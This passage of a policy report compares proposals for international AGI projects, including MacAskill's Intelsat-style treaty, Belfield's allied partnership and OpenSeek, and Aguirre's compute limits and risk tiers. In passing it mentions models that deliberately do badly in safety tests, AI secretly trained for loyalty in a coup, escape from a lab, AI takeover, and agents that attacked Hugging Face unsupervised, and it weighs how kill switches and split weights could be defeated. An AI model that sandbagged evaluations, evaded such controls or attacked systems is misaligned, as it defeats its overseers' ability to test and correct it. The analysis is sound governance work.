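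But for fourteen kinds of important decision, the United States needed another 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia together had only 8.5%, so at least one European country had to agree. On some of these decisions, including budgets and launches, the requirement dropped to 8.5% if there was no agreement after 60 days, so the Europeans could delay them but not block them. In practice most decisions were unanimous.

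Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and covered every inhabited part of the world in time to broadcast the 1969 moon landing. A Soviet rival, Intersputnik, followed in 1971 and stayed small. The United States had won early agreement partly by promising to renegotiate later. The permanent agreements of 1973 capped the US share of votes at 40% and took management away from COMSAT. Intelsat later lost business to regional satellites and fibre-optic cables, and its members privatised it in 2001.

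Forethought takes this history as proof that countries can jointly build a commercially and strategically important technology. The history also shows a dominant country giving up some control without outside pressure, since the United States committed to a shared system before consulting its allies.

But Washington had to share something, because satellites were of little use without ground stations in other countries. An AGI in Texas, by contrast, could do most of its work without any other country's consent. The allies' main influence would come earlier, from supplying the chips and chipmaking machines needed to build it. Armed forces also set up their own satellite systems, so no member of Intelsat had to trust the others with its defence. The military uses of AGI would be much harder to separate from the rest.

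### Intelsat for AGI

The philosopher William MacAskill turned the example into a plan, with a draft treaty, in Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026). He is tentative about the whole idea and says that many of the details are certain to be wrong. He wants to have a specific proposal ready in case political opinion suddenly changes.

Under MacAskill's demanding definition, AGI must do essentially all economically useful tasks more cheaply than people at any level of expertise. He most wants the project to have at least a short monopoly on building AGI, so that its developers can pause, and to prevent any one country from controlling superintelligence.

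**Membership.** Five of the nine founders would be the "Five Eyes" intelligence partners: the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia and New Zealand. The other four, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany, are essential to making advanced chips. Taiwan is more important to chipmaking than any of them, but MacAskill leaves it out of the founding group to make it easier for China to join. Taiwan and China could both join later. He concedes that such a small group is unrepresentative and unjust to most of the world's population, but argues that it may be the only realistic alternative to control by one country.

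**The ban.** Members would need the project's permission to train a model with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, about fifty times the estimate for GPT-4. They would also have to let the project check that the model wasn't learning to automate AI research. This is looser than MAGIC's ban, since a company could still get approval for a very large model that did something other than AI research.

Countries outside the project could qualify as "in good standing" if they kept to the same limit and didn't attack the members. They could then buy access to the project's AI, trade in AI products and receive some free equity. The members would also promise not to use AI to undermine these countries' sovereignty. Countries that didn't qualify would lose all AI-related trade.

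**Equity.** The project would sell shares, like a company:

| Holder | Share of equity |
|---|---|
| United States | 52% |
| The other eight founders together | 15% |
| Countries in good standing | 10% |
| Later buyers, including companies | 23% |

Half of the 10% given free to countries would be divided equally and the other half by population. India would get roughly 1%. Only countries with more than 1% of the investment would have a seat on the board, so the free shares would bring income but not much power. Companies and individuals could buy shares and collect profits but not vote.

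**Development.** The project would hire one or more companies, such as Anthropic, OpenAI or Google DeepMind, and pay for training runs perhaps three or ten times larger than they would otherwise be. It would favour helpful capabilities over dangerous ones and would eventually build superintelligence. MacAskill accepts that the extra money would bring AGI sooner, but thinks this is worthwhile if the developers gain a large enough lead to pause and resume development when they choose. The benefit depends on their actually pausing, and the previous section gave reasons to doubt that the leader in a race would do so.

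The arrangement would be temporary, as Intelsat's was. Members would have to agree on permanent rules within five years of reaching AGI, or by 2045 if that came first. In the 1960s, the United States lost some of its power because of the delay. This time, whoever controlled the AGI in those five years might be strong enough to dictate the permanent rules.

### Who would win a vote?

Most decisions would need a simple majority. The United States would hold 52% of the vote, so it could pass or block any of these decisions alone.

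Major decisions need two thirds of the votes and the agreement of two thirds of the founders (six of nine). These decisions include choosing the companies, setting limits on the goals the AI learns, deploying a model and releasing its weights.

Suppose that countries buy all the remaining shares, so that every share carries a vote. The United States and the other eight founders then have 67% of the votes, just above the 66.7% they need. If the eight hold equal amounts, each has slightly under 1.9%. If one of them objects, the founders' total falls to about 65%, and the proposal fails unless countries outside the founding group support it. If only five of the eight side with the United States, the proposal meets the requirement for six founders but has just over 61% of the votes, so it needs another 5.3 points from other countries. Even a country as small as New Zealand would have some influence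 under these rules.

That influence could disappear if companies buy the shares, because their shares have no votes. Forethought doesn't settle whether the two thirds refers to all the equity or only to the part that can vote. The difference is large:

| Equity that counts towards the two thirds | US share | All nine founders |
|---|---|---|
| All of it | 52% | 67% |
| All except the 23% for later buyers | 67.5% | 87% |
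| Only the founders' shares | 77.6% | 100% |

The second row applies if companies buy the whole 23%, or before anyone has bought any of it. The third applies if the free shares carry no votes either. In both cases the United States has two thirds of the votes by itself and needs only five other founders to agree. If the four other members of the Five Eyes agreed, it would need one more.

The draft treaty leaves out even this obstacle. MacAskill's summary of the plan requires both two thirds of the votes and two thirds of the founders, but the treaty text in his appendix mentions only the votes. If only voting shares counted, the United States alone could decide when to deploy an AGI and could amend the treaty. The omission is probably an oversight that a sentence or two would correct, but it shows how much the allies' protection depends on small details in the rules.

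Votes matter only if the United States respects the result, so MacAskill adds physical safeguards meant to stop it from seizing the data centres once it has AGI. Half of the project's computing power would be in the United States and half in other founding countries. The data centres would have kill switches that the leaders of every founding member could use. The project would also encrypt the model weights and give each founder a part, so that nobody could unlock them unless six of the nine founders agreed.

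MacAskill proposes splitting the weights only "if technically feasible", and it may not be. A model has to be unlocked before anyone can use it, and whoever controls the building may then be able to copy it. Some chips have protected areas that would make this harder, but Brundage wrote in *My recent lecture at Berkeley* (2024) that a full-sized frontier model wouldn't fit inside them. The companies that trained the model would also have had the weights. A kill switch has a similar weakness, since a government that had decided to break the treaty could try to disconnect it first. The safeguards might give the allies a warning and some time to react, but they can't protect the treaty from the country that hosts half the machines.

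### Who else might share control, and how

Belfield, a researcher at Cambridge, would give the allies less. His US-led Allied Public-Private Partnership would include the United States, the UK, several EU countries, Japan, South Korea, Taiwan, Canada and Australia, together with companies such as Nvidia, TSMC and OpenAI. His model is the F-35 fighter plane, which several allies helped to pay for under American leadership. A country's contribution affected how early it got its planes and how much of the technology it could see. Belfield also mentions that the F-35 became notorious for delays and cost overruns.

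He rejects voting systems that give every country a say, because they could lead to deadlock or leave the United States outvoted. Instead, the United States would make the decisions after notifying or consulting the others. The allies' main protection would be their ability to leave with their money and chips. That threat would be strong while the project still needed new chips, but would weaken once it had a finished AGI. The computers would be in the United States, guarded by its security services, so the United States would in practice control the weights.

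The partnership wouldn't start out exclusive. Belfield describes five phases:

1. Governments agree on a pilot project and order the next generation of chips in advance.
2. The project builds a large cluster of computers and trains a frontier model on it.
3. If that goes well, members pay for a bigger cluster and another model.
4. Other private and national projects join, and chipmakers sell their best chips first, or even only, to the partnership for a set period.
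5. The partnership makes agreements with rival powers and becomes a place where they can monitor AI development.

The race between Western companies would continue until the fourth phase, when a shortage of chips would have the same effect as a ban. The gradual approach lets governments find out whether they can run such a project before they commit to it fully, but the partnership would at first be one more competitor. Belfield rules out a joint project with China as neither feasible nor desirable, so the race with China could continue even at the end.

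Miles Brundage, a former head of policy research at OpenAI, imagines a coalition that starts small and keeps adding countries and companies. His "5-4-5 Plan" is named after the levels its members would reach on three scales, each level being the highest on its scale. They would first reach level 5 security for model weights, then level 4 AI safety, and only then build and share level 5 AI capabilities. Security comes first because if the members pooled their knowledge of how to make AI powerful without it, a thief could steal everything at once.

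Brundage wants to pool the technology but distribute control over it. The more serious a decision, the more people would have to approve it. Some decisions might go to randomly chosen members of the public, because a country with a secret AI project could otherwise use its vote to slow the others down. Nobody could remove the weights without a visible series of decisions involving many people. He leaves several difficult matters open, including military uses and which companies could sell the results.

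His coalition would depend mainly on a very large lead. He argues that if the coalition had enough of the world's chips and engineers, a small project couldn't catch up even by ignoring safety completely. But the coalition wouldn't have that lead in its early years, and he doesn't assume that progress elsewhere would stop while it worked on security and safety. Companies would have to work on both while still competing with one another.

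In *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*, Goldstein and Salib (2025) take the opposite view from Belfield about China. They want the American and Chinese governments to merge a leading laboratory from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek, into one that might be called OpenSeek. Both governments would put their AI investments into it. The laboratory would train a single base model and adapt it into American and Chinese versions.

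Goldstein and Salib's argument relies on software being almost free to copy. If the leader in a race shares its model, the other country catches up immediately and neither gains a decisive advantage. A promise to share wouldn't be enough, because each country could keep its best model secret. But if the joint laboratory is the best in the world, each country knows that it already has the best model. Goldstein and Salib prefer a joint laboratory to disarmament, which would mean giving up AI's benefits in medicine, science and the economy.

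The plan doesn't require either country to ban other laboratories, so it works only while OpenSeek stays ahead of them. If American officials suspected that a Chinese company was about to overtake OpenSeek, they would have the same reason to race as before. Goldstein and Salib also don't say who would hold the base model's weights.

They also want the two countries to have roughly equal computing power for running the model, since a country with 10,000 times as many copies would still be far stronger. This may be the hardest part for Washington to accept, because it would have to give up the lead in computing power that its export controls protect.

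The table sets the main proposals side by side.

| Proposal | Members | Limits on rival developers | Funding | Control of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| European CERN for AI | EU and nearby countries, plus trusted partners | None | EU, members and companies | The institution, under its members |
| MAGIC | Any country that signs the treaty | Ban above a compute threshold | Member countries | MAGIC alone |
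| Intelsat for AGI | Nine founders; others may buy in | Permission needed above 10²⁷ FLOP | Investors, in proportion to their shares | Split between the founders, if feasible |
| Belfield's partnership | The United States, its allies and companies | Priority for chips, at a late stage | Governments, companies and private investors | In practice, the United States |
| Brundage's CERN for AI | A growing group of countries and companies | Mainly a large lead | Governments and companies | The coalition, with wide approval |
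| OpenSeek | The United States and China | None | Both governments | Not settled |

Only MAGIC combines a strict ban with possible joint leadership by the United States and China. MacAskill would welcome China as a member of his proposed project, but the United States could win every ordinary vote. China would have to stop its own frontier training in exchange for a minority share, and Chinese leaders who feared American superintelligence might not feel much safer if China owned part of it.

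## Would a single programme be safer than several developers?

Supporters of a single programme argue that a developer with no close rival can afford to be careful. Their argument has three steps:

1. A monopoly removes the nearest rivals, which gives the programme a longer lead.
2. The programme spends that lead on pauses and tests.
3. There are fewer copies of the model weights to guard, so a thief is less likely to create a new rival.

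Any of these steps could fail, and a programme that went exactly to plan would still give enormous power to whoever ran it.

### Would a monopoly lengthen the lead?

A developer that wants to stay ahead can pause only until its nearest rival catches up. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, assumes that Chinese models are about seven months behind American ones. If the leading American company is three months ahead of the next, merging all the American companies would extend the longest possible pause from three months to about seven, even if the merged project worked no faster than the leading company had.

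Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson examine a merger like this in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They expect it to reduce racing between Western companies, though teams inside the project could still race each other. Regulation could also reduce racing without a merger. A merger would lose some benefits of competition, which gives companies a reason to scrutinise each other's systems, publish safety research and make products that customers trust.

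They are less sure how a merged project would affect the race with China. Pooling the West's computing power should speed up its work and lengthen its lead, but China might centralise its own developers in response, and might do so faster. It might also try to slow the United States down, for example by blockading Taiwan. The merged project could lose time to bureaucracy and a lack of new ideas.

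Suppose American developers are 24 months from AGI and Chinese developers are 31 months from it, and that centralising makes a country's progress a quarter faster. (The numbers are only for illustration.)

| | US reaches AGI after | China reaches AGI after | US lead over China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither centralises | 24 months | 31 months | 7 months |
| Only the US centralises | 19.2 months | 31 months | 11.8 months |
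| Both centralise | 19.2 months | 24.8 months | 5.6 months |
| Both centralise, but bureaucracy cancels the American gain | 24 months | 24.8 months | 0.8 months |

If both countries centralise equally well, the American lead over China shrinks, because the same percentage cut in development time saves more months for the country that is further behind. The merged project could still pause for longer than a company with an American rival three months behind it, but in the last row it has almost no lead left to use for safety.

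Hadshar and Davidson think a Western merger would probably intensify the race with China. They could be wrong if China doesn't have enough chips to keep up. But China does not yet seem to be racing to AGI, so a merger might provoke the race that its supporters fear and that Rendall and colleagues want to avoid. A programme that included China from the start would carry less of this risk, but neither MacAskill nor Belfield proposes one.

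### Would the programme use its lead?

MacAskill thinks pausing for even a few months at a time could be hugely valuable during an intelligence explosion. A monopoly could also speed up the less dangerous uses of AI and forbid the worst ones without losing customers to a competitor. But a monopoly would pause only if the people in charge were willing to. Hadshar and Davidson warn that a government that merged its companies to beat China might find pausing politically harder than before, even with a larger lead.

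Hastings-Woodhouse (2025), in *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, proposes seven safety features for a project run by the US government, without taking a position on whether such a project should exist. She sees one key advantage of centralisation as the ability to set a single list of "pause thresholds", capabilities at which development must stop until there are effective safeguards. When companies set their own thresholds, competition gives each company a reason to relax its own. A central project would also have one board that could decide directly whether to train a larger model or let staff use it for research, whereas the American nuclear regulator has to oversee 54 power plants.

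Most of her other safeguards don't depend on centralisation. Before any project exists, the government could pay for better tests of dangerous capabilities. Research on verifying a treaty could happen outside the core project, because it is less sensitive and other countries could help. Companies already have safety frameworks, and Anthropic has a team that tries to find flaws in its alignment methods. Even the shared thresholds could come from a law covering every company. The advantage of a central board is that it could stop its own training run without first finding out what a company was doing.

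The board would still need to know when to stop. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that many current tests measure abilities far below the level that could cause a catastrophe, and that a model may deliberately do badly in a test. She suggests that a failure to develop reliable tests in time should be a reason to pause.

### Would the weights be easier to guard?

Fewer projects mean fewer security systems that can fail. But some weak points grow with a project's size, because a bigger project has more people and buildings to protect. Hadshar and Davidson point out that if a single project were much bigger than all the separate ones together, thieves could have more ways in. A single project would also be a more tempting target, and spies might attack it before its defences were ready.

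They expect a single project's weights to be harder to steal, but they also expect China to try harder to steal them. Centralisation might therefore do more to stop criminals and weaker states than China. They also think the US government could provide good enough security for several companies, or require the companies to have it.

An international programme also has the problem of sharing secrets between governments. Belfield expects an allied project to be less secure than a national one but more secure than a company. MacAskill's plan would put half the computers outside the United States, which would give the allies some protection against the US government but also create more sites for spies to target.

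### Who would catch its mistakes?

If three companies each build an AGI with an independent 10% chance of causing a disaster, the chance of at least one disaster is about 27%. A single programme would then be safer even if its AGI had a 25% chance of causing one. But if all three companies use the same methods and their AGIs would fail for the same reason, the chance of disaster is only 10%, and a single programme with a 25% risk would be much worse. Today's companies train their models in similar ways, so having fewer attempts probably reduces the risk by less than the first calculation implies.

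Rivals may also notice each other's mistakes. Under a monopoly, fewer outsiders have both the expertise to find a problem and a reason to expose it. The attack on Hugging Face, which OpenAI's own staff missed, shows why outsiders matter, although Hugging Face was the victim, not a rival developer.

The usual reply is that a programme can have critics on its own staff. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes one team to audit its safety work and another to estimate the risk of catastrophe at each stage. An employee who thought a decision was dangerous could appeal to a panel outside their chain of command, and could stay anonymous by having someone else present the case. She also wants technical experts to have votes on the board. She cites as a warning the committee that advised the American president on atomic energy in 1945, which consulted a panel of four physicists but gave them no vote.

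These measures would help, but the critics would work for the organisation they were criticising and depend on it for information. An international programme has an advantage over a national one because each member government could send its own experts, who would have less reason to protect the programme's managers. However, these experts would need full access to the models, and every extra person with access makes the weights harder to secure.

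### Would it concentrate power?

Hadshar and Davidson consider concentration of power the strongest reason not to merge Western projects. A single project would have more resources than any company has now, and no competitor with similar technology to hold it back. Competing companies have to sell their best systems or lose customers, while a monopoly could keep its best AI for itself. A government can also supervise one project more closely than several, so the project and the government would become less independent of each other.

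A single programme would make a coup easier. Someone could secretly train the AI to be loyal to them, and there would be fewer outside experts who could discover it. The project could have rules against this, and could let companies adapt and sell its models. But these safeguards are easier to reverse than competition, and Hadshar and Davidson ask what would stop a very powerful project from ignoring them.

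MacAskill proposes dividing control between governments. He concedes in Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* that the United States might refuse to let its allies have kill switches for its data centres. As an alternative, each founding country could own some of the chips and be able to destroy them. This would be easier for the United States to accept, but it would be a weaker safeguard because the American chips would remain after the allies destroyed theirs.

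Forethought's *AGI and World Government* (2026) describes an extreme version of the concern about power. It supposes that developers can align AGI. Somebody then has to decide what goals and rules the AGI follows, and the obvious candidate is the project's governing board. If an intelligence explosion quickly turned the AGI into superintelligence, the board might be able to automate more than 99% of the economy, build an army and disarm every other country without bloodshed. The project would in effect be a world government, and the board would decide whether to give up any of its power.

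Forethought calls the idea that a single project could become a world government speculative. It says the outcome depends on who runs the project, how fast the intelligence explosion is, how long it lasts and how little it relies on outsiders. A company is the least likely to become a world government, because its own government could take it over first. Other countries might restrain a national project by threatening war or withholding chipmaking equipment. A coalition that included the whole chip supply chain would be harder to restrain.

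An international programme is more likely than a company to end up ruling the world. Forethought still prefers an international programme, partly because it expects a government to take over a successful company in a hurry, without involving allied countries. If one member of a coalition became authoritarian, the others could resist.

The same note favours a coalition of democracies over a programme run by every country. One reason it gives is that replacing a dictator with a government that represents 100 million people multiplies the number of people represented by 100 million, while then extending representation to all 8 billion people multiplies it by only another 80. Forethought also cites a survey of 24 countries in which 64% of people thought that rule by a strong leader or the military would be a good way to govern, compared with 31% in the countries most likely to join a programme.

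The calculation counts every citizen of a member country as represented, which overstates how representative the coalition would be. In practice a small board would make the decisions, much of its work would be secret, and a voter in Ottawa or Tokyo might have little influence over the board.

Forethought's reasoning also supports several features of MacAskill's plan. A temporary arrangement would let people design a better one later with AGI's help. Fixed voting shares would stop a country that could create millions of digital citizens from outvoting everyone else. Benefits and promises of independence would give countries outside the coalition less reason to steal the weights, cut corners on safety to catch up, or attack the data centres. Forethought says the possibility of a world government makes these features more desirable, but does not claim to have weighed every argument for and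 against them.

A programme this powerful may also struggle to win government support. Finke expects few governments to want an organisation that could become powerful compared with any one of them. *The Tragedy of Productivity* (2025) warns that a single global project could be worse than the problem it is meant to solve. Banning AGI would not entirely avoid the risks of concentrated power, however. *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* points out that a long moratorium would also need central control over computing power, which an authoritarian government could abuse.

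### Slow committees and large budgets

An international committee could move so slowly that a rival catches up, or it could make bad decisions. Customers and investors can leave a badly run company for a better one, but they would have no alternative to a monopoly. Competition only partly solves this problem, because it rewards the company that makes useful products fastest, which may not be the one that makes them safest.

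Forethought tries to limit the damage by giving other countries influence over only a few decisions. The United States would run the project from day to day, but it would also decide alone anything taken away from the committee. For instance, the draft treaty's list of major decisions does not include pausing. A policy for developing AI responsibly would need two thirds of the votes, so whether the allies could insist on a pause would depend on how that policy was worded.

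A slow committee is less dangerous if the rules make it easy to stop training and hard to resume it. Hastings-Woodhouse would let even junior technical staff halt a training run immediately, though more senior people would have to approve a longer pause. Before training resumed, the technical team would have to show the board why it was safe, and more than a simple majority would have to agree. If the board couldn't decide, training would stay paused. That default is sensible for a programme with a long lead, but if a rival were close behind, the programme would soon be under pressure to change the rules.

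Governments could also bring AGI sooner by pooling their money. MacAskill accepts an earlier arrival in exchange for a lead that lets the developers pause and resume their work. Like Aschenbrenner, he thinks extra time is more valuable once AI can do much of the safety research. He adds that if these AI researchers are only about as capable as people, developers could probably control them or pay them, even if they were imperfectly aligned.

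Suppose the extra money brings AGI forward by twelve months but gives the project a lead that lets it pause for six. The world loses twelve months of safety research before AGI and gains six months afterwards. That is worthwhile if researchers get more than twice as much done per month during the pause, which is quite plausible if AI can do much of the work. But the twelve months are lost even if the project then loses its lead or decides not to pause. People would also have to check the research, and Hastings-Woodhouse notes that if AI makes development 30 times faster, reviewing it could take at least 30 times as many hours of human work.

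### Does it matter who builds it?

Some opponents of AGI object to any exemption for an international laboratory. They argue that if nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, it could escape from a laboratory run by twenty governments as easily as from one run by a company. They also object to any compute limit that applies to everyone except the programme. If the limit is low enough that exceeding it is clearly safe, countries will want to exceed it for their own projects. If it is high enough that exceeding it may be dangerous, the programme would face the same danger.

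The objection is correct that changing a laboratory's owner does not solve any technical problem. Finke agrees that a global project would address the risks only indirectly, by letting its members put more resources into safety. But the time and effort put into safety can affect whether researchers solve the problem before somebody builds the dangerous system.

Suppose that competing companies would leave one year for the remaining work on alignment and a single programme would leave three. If the work takes six months, the companies finish in time and the programme is unnecessary. If it takes two years, only the programme finishes in time. If it takes ten years, both fail unless they are willing to wait. So a programme that will build AGI on a fixed schedule helps only if the problem is moderately hard. Nobody knows whether it is. Hastings-Woodhouse quotes a passage in which Anthropic says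 that making advanced AI safe could be anywhere from very easy to impossible.

A programme that will wait as long as necessary answers the objection better. Under MAGIC's rules, or those of Hastings-Woodhouse, developers could build a system only if they could show it was safe. She admits that nobody can yet make a full safety case for systems much more advanced than today's, so following her rules would delay AGI.

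But the programme would then be very close to a ban, and a ban is easier to defend because telling every country that nobody may build AGI is simpler than telling them that only one group may. The programme's main advantage over a ban is that it would do safety research on advanced systems, which may matter a great deal if results from weaker systems don't carry over.

### How the alternatives compare

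A single programme can be better than one alternative and worse than another. MacAskill compares an international project led by democracies with three others:

| Alternative | Advantages of an international project | Disadvantages |
|---|---|---|
| A US government project | Limits the power of any one country; is more legitimate; makes a formal agreement to share benefits more likely; may have a larger lead | More bureaucracy, which could let rivals catch up or lead to dangerous mistakes; more people to keep secrets |
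| Private companies under regulation | Makes a monopoly more likely, which could reduce racing and leave more time for safety; may have better security | Concentrates power, which somebody could abuse; less innovation |
| A UN-led project | Is more feasible; makes fewer concessions to authoritarian countries; is less likely to get stuck in the Security Council | Is less legitimate; is less likely to include China, which could lead to racing or conflict |

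MacAskill tentatively prefers the international project to all three. He is least sure that it is better than well-regulated companies, and his doubts have grown since he first wrote the note. In a footnote, he says he now thinks it more likely that a software-only intelligence explosion would be fairly muted, and that ordinary commercial incentives would solve alignment. Evidence from later in 2026 makes both views look less certain. METR found that AI was speeding up AI research, although not by enough to show that an explosion is coming. The attack on Hugging Face showed that commercial incentives had not yet produced agents that reliably obey the rules.

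Belfield also ranks companies as less safe than an allied government project. He argues that shareholders, competitors and limited cash push companies to release AI quickly, and that companies don't have to pay for the harm they cause to others.

Hadshar and Davidson think a single Western project would probably do more harm than good, because it would concentrate power, but they are very uncertain. Much depends on how likely AI is to take over, which they put at less than 10%. Suppose that centralising would cut this risk by a fifth but raise the risk of a permanent dictatorship by two percentage points, and that the two outcomes are equally bad. Centralising isn't worth it if the risk of takeover is 8%, because it cuts that risk by only 1.6 points, but it clearly is if the risk is 40%, because the cut is then 8 points. So people who agree about how governments behave can still disagree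 about centralisation if they disagree about alignment.

Hadshar and Davidson reject the view that the debate is pointless because rising costs will eventually leave only one developer. They argue that if AGI earns more than twice what it costs to train, two developers can split the revenue and both make money. Competition law also discourages monopolies. Hadshar and Davidson think the difference between a good and a bad version of either arrangement matters more than the choice between one project and several.

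They also suggest compromises. Several companies could continue to compete, but would need a central body's approval to train a much more capable model. This would control the pace of development without giving one organisation all the best AI. Alternatively, a single project could do only the initial training and safety tests, then share models nearly as capable as its best with companies that would adapt and sell them. This would give more people access to advanced AI, but the project would still have the most powerful model and would need strong outside checks.

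## What would it mean to build narrow AI instead of AGI?

Few opponents of AGI want to stop AI altogether. Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the dangers of AI, would let companies keep building most kinds of AI that people use now. He mainly wants to stop them from combining high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence in one system. Two related designs, comprehensive AI services and Scientist AI, are meant to provide much of what an AGI could do without the need for such an agent.

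### Three properties

People are autonomous, general and intelligent, so an AI with all three properties could replace them instead of helping them. If an AI lacks autonomy, somebody has to act on its answers. If it lacks generality, it can't do much outside its field. If it isn't very intelligent, people have a better chance of noticing and correcting what it does wrong.

Keep the Future Human's *Appendixes* give a test for each property:

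- **Strong autonomy.** The system can carry out long tasks or complex real-world actions without much human oversight, or somebody could easily make it do so. Driverless cars and financial trading bots pass this test, but GPT-4 doesn't.
- **Strong generality.** The system can do a wide range of tasks, including some that its developers didn't train it for, and can learn new ones. GPT-4 passes, but AlphaFold doesn't.
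- **Strong intelligence.** The system matches human experts at the tasks it does best. A general system has to do so across a broad range of tasks. AlphaFold and OpenAI's o3 model pass, but GPT-4 doesn't.

The table applies these tests to four systems.

| System | Autonomy | Generality | Intelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaFold | Weak | Weak | Strong |
| A driverless car | Strong | Weak | Strong, if it drives as well as an expert |
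| A chatbot based on GPT-4 | Weak | Strong | Weak |
| A coding agent from 2026 | Strong | Strong | Probably strong |

The last row is debatable, because Aguirre listed advanced coding assistants as tool AI in March 2025. These assistants have since become much more independent. By August 2026, Claude was leading about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research and development, and the agents that attacked Hugging Face had worked for days without supervision.

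A model can become strongly autonomous without any change in its design. Aguirre points out that if each step of a 20-step task is 97% reliable, the whole task succeeds only about half the time. At 90% per step it succeeds 12% of the time, and at 99.5% it succeeds 90% of the time. A modest improvement in accuracy can turn an assistant that needs constant checking into an agent that people leave to work alone.

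The test for autonomy covers any system that somebody could easily turn into an agent, which can include chatbots. Anthropic, for example, sells Claude both as a chatbot and as a coding agent. A chatbot from 2026 may therefore belong in the last row of the table even if it only answers questions.

Other systems are hard to place for different reasons. Driving looks like a narrow task, but Aguirre notes that a reliable driverless car needs extensive knowledge of the world, such as that a child may follow a ball into the road. MuZero, a Google DeepMind program that plays games, counts as both general and intelligent. It would therefore face stricter rules than AlphaFold, although it is hard to see how it could hurt anyone. An expert AI for virology might be narrow and do nothing without instructions, but could still help somebody make a biological weapon. Aguirre would regulate it more strictly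 than its three properties alone would warrant.

### Limits on compute

Aguirre distinguishes between AI that governments should prohibit and AI that they should manage. A prohibition needs a clear line, and he doubts that everyone will ever agree on whether a particular system is an AGI. He therefore proposes two limits that inspectors could measure:

- No AI output may depend on more than 10²⁷ FLOP of computation in total.
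- No AI system may run at more than 10²⁰ FLOP per second.

MacAskill's project could permit systems trained with more than 10²⁷ FLOP, which no developer had built when he wrote. But Aguirre would prohibit them until countries agreed to raise the limit.

The speed limit is there because a model can do better by spending more computation on each problem, even with no further training. Aguirre estimates that a model like GPT-4 needs 10¹⁵ to 10¹⁶ FLOP per second to process text as fast as a person, so the limit would let it work at least 10,000 times faster. But he estimates that o3, which works through a problem at length before answering, needed roughly 10²⁰ FLOP per second to solve a set of abstract puzzles at human speed. On these rough figures from early 2025, the limit leaves plenty of room for ordinary writing but little for difficult reasoning. More efficient software would allow models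 to do more within the same limit.

A speed of 10²⁰ FLOP per second requires about 100,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips, or 10,000 of the newer B200s. A cluster running at that speed would take almost four months to reach the training limit.

Governments would start collecting information well below these limits. Companies would have to report any model that took more than 10²⁵ FLOP to train or that ran at more than 10¹⁸ FLOP per second. At first they would send in estimates every three months. Later, every model output would carry cryptographic proof of the computation behind it.

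The counting rules are meant to prevent companies from hiding computation in earlier models. A developer has to count every calculation that could have changed the final output, including those used to prepare data and to generate any AI-made material in it. The count goes back to the last point where a person made a significant change. Suppose a company trains a large model with 9 × 10²⁶ FLOP, then uses its answers to train a small model with another 2 × 10²⁶. The small model counts as 1.1 × 10²⁷ FLOP, which is over the limit, although neither training run exceeds it alone. If people try several versions of a model and choose one, the rejected versions don't count.

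This method works when a company knows where its data came from. But many developers train on internet text, some of which chatbots wrote. Taken literally, the rule would add the computation behind those chatbots to the total for every model that learned from their text, and no developer could calculate that total. Regulators would need to allow estimates or ignore small contributions.

Aguirre suggests enforcing the limits with AI chips that stop working unless they regularly receive a new licence, much as a phone company can lock a stolen phone. An international agreement would extend the limits to other countries and could lower them as algorithms improved.

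### Liability and licences

New laws can take years. Aguirre mentions that the EU's AI Act took about three and a half years from proposal to taking effect, so he would begin by making companies liable for harm done by systems that combine all three properties.

This liability would be strict, so a company would have to pay for harm even if it had been careful. American law already treats explosives this way. Liability would also be "joint and several", so every company that helped create or host a system would be responsible for the whole harm. For example, one company might train a model, another turn it into an agent and a third run it on its computers. If the agent wrecked a hospital's records, the hospital could claim the full amount from any of the three, and the companies would have to settle the shares between themselves. Executives and board members would be personally liable for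 gross negligence or wilful misconduct, with criminal penalties in the worst cases. A judge could also order a company to stop training or running a dangerous system.

A company would return to ordinary liability, under which it pays only if it was at fault, if it could show that its system met at least one of these conditions:

- It used at most a tenth of the compute that the two limits allow.
- It was weak, meaning roughly below expert level at its intended tasks.
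- It was narrow, with a fixed and quite limited set of tasks.
- It was passive, so that even after modest changes it could do little without direct human control.
- It came with a guarantee that it was safe, secure and controllable.

The exemption for small systems is surprisingly broad. A coding agent with all three properties could qualify just because its developer used less than 10²⁶ FLOP. That threshold is about five times the compute needed for GPT-4.

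Aguirre accepts that liability isn't the right way to prevent large-scale disasters, so he wants governments to add licensing. It would rely on safety cases, which are structured arguments, backed by evidence, that an AI system is safe enough. He sorts AI into five risk tiers.

| Tier | Systems | Required before training | Required before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| RT-0 | Strong in none of the three properties | Nothing | Nothing |
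| RT-1 | Strong in one | Nothing | Possibly an approved safety case, depending on the use |
| RT-2 | Strong in two | Registration with a national authority | An approved safety case and independent audits |
| RT-3 | Strong in all three | An approved safety and security plan | A safety case that guarantees limited risk, and safeguards such as a permanent off-switch |
| RT-4 | Over either compute limit | Prohibited | Prohibited |

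AlphaFold and a GPT-4 chatbot would be in RT-1, a good driverless car in RT-2 and a 2026 coding agent in RT-3. So the plan bans only the largest systems that combine the three properties, and doesn't allow the rest until there is a guarantee.

For that guarantee, Aguirre wants a number for the probability of failure and a good reason to believe it, as engineers provide in other safety-critical fields. The strongest reason would be a mathematical proof, for instance that people can always shut the system down. Such proofs currently work only for short programs and simple properties, although he hopes that AI will make longer ones possible. If regulators applied RT-3 strictly today, they would probably have to take many coding agents off the market. A developer could try to get an agent into a lower tier by limiting it to a few tasks or requiring a person to approve its actions, but the autonomy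 test would make that difficult if users could easily remove the restriction.

### Many services instead of one agent

In his 2019 report *Reframing Superintelligence*, the engineer Eric Drexler proposed comprehensive AI services, a growing collection of systems that each do a bounded task with limited time and resources. Together, these systems could eventually do everything an AGI could, including developing new services. Many people had instead imagined advanced AI as a single agent with long-term goals.

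Suppose a company wants a better battery. One AI service searches the scientific literature, another suggests materials, a third simulates them and a fourth estimates the cost of production. Engineers choose which suggestions to pursue. Each service stops when it delivers its result, and none has the goal of making batteries.

Unlike narrow AI, Drexler's collection of services as a whole can cover any subject. Even a single service may need broad knowledge. A good translation service has to know something about almost everything people write about, but its task is limited to translation. Drexler's idea also differs from proposals to restrict AI that does AI research, because he expected services to automate that research.

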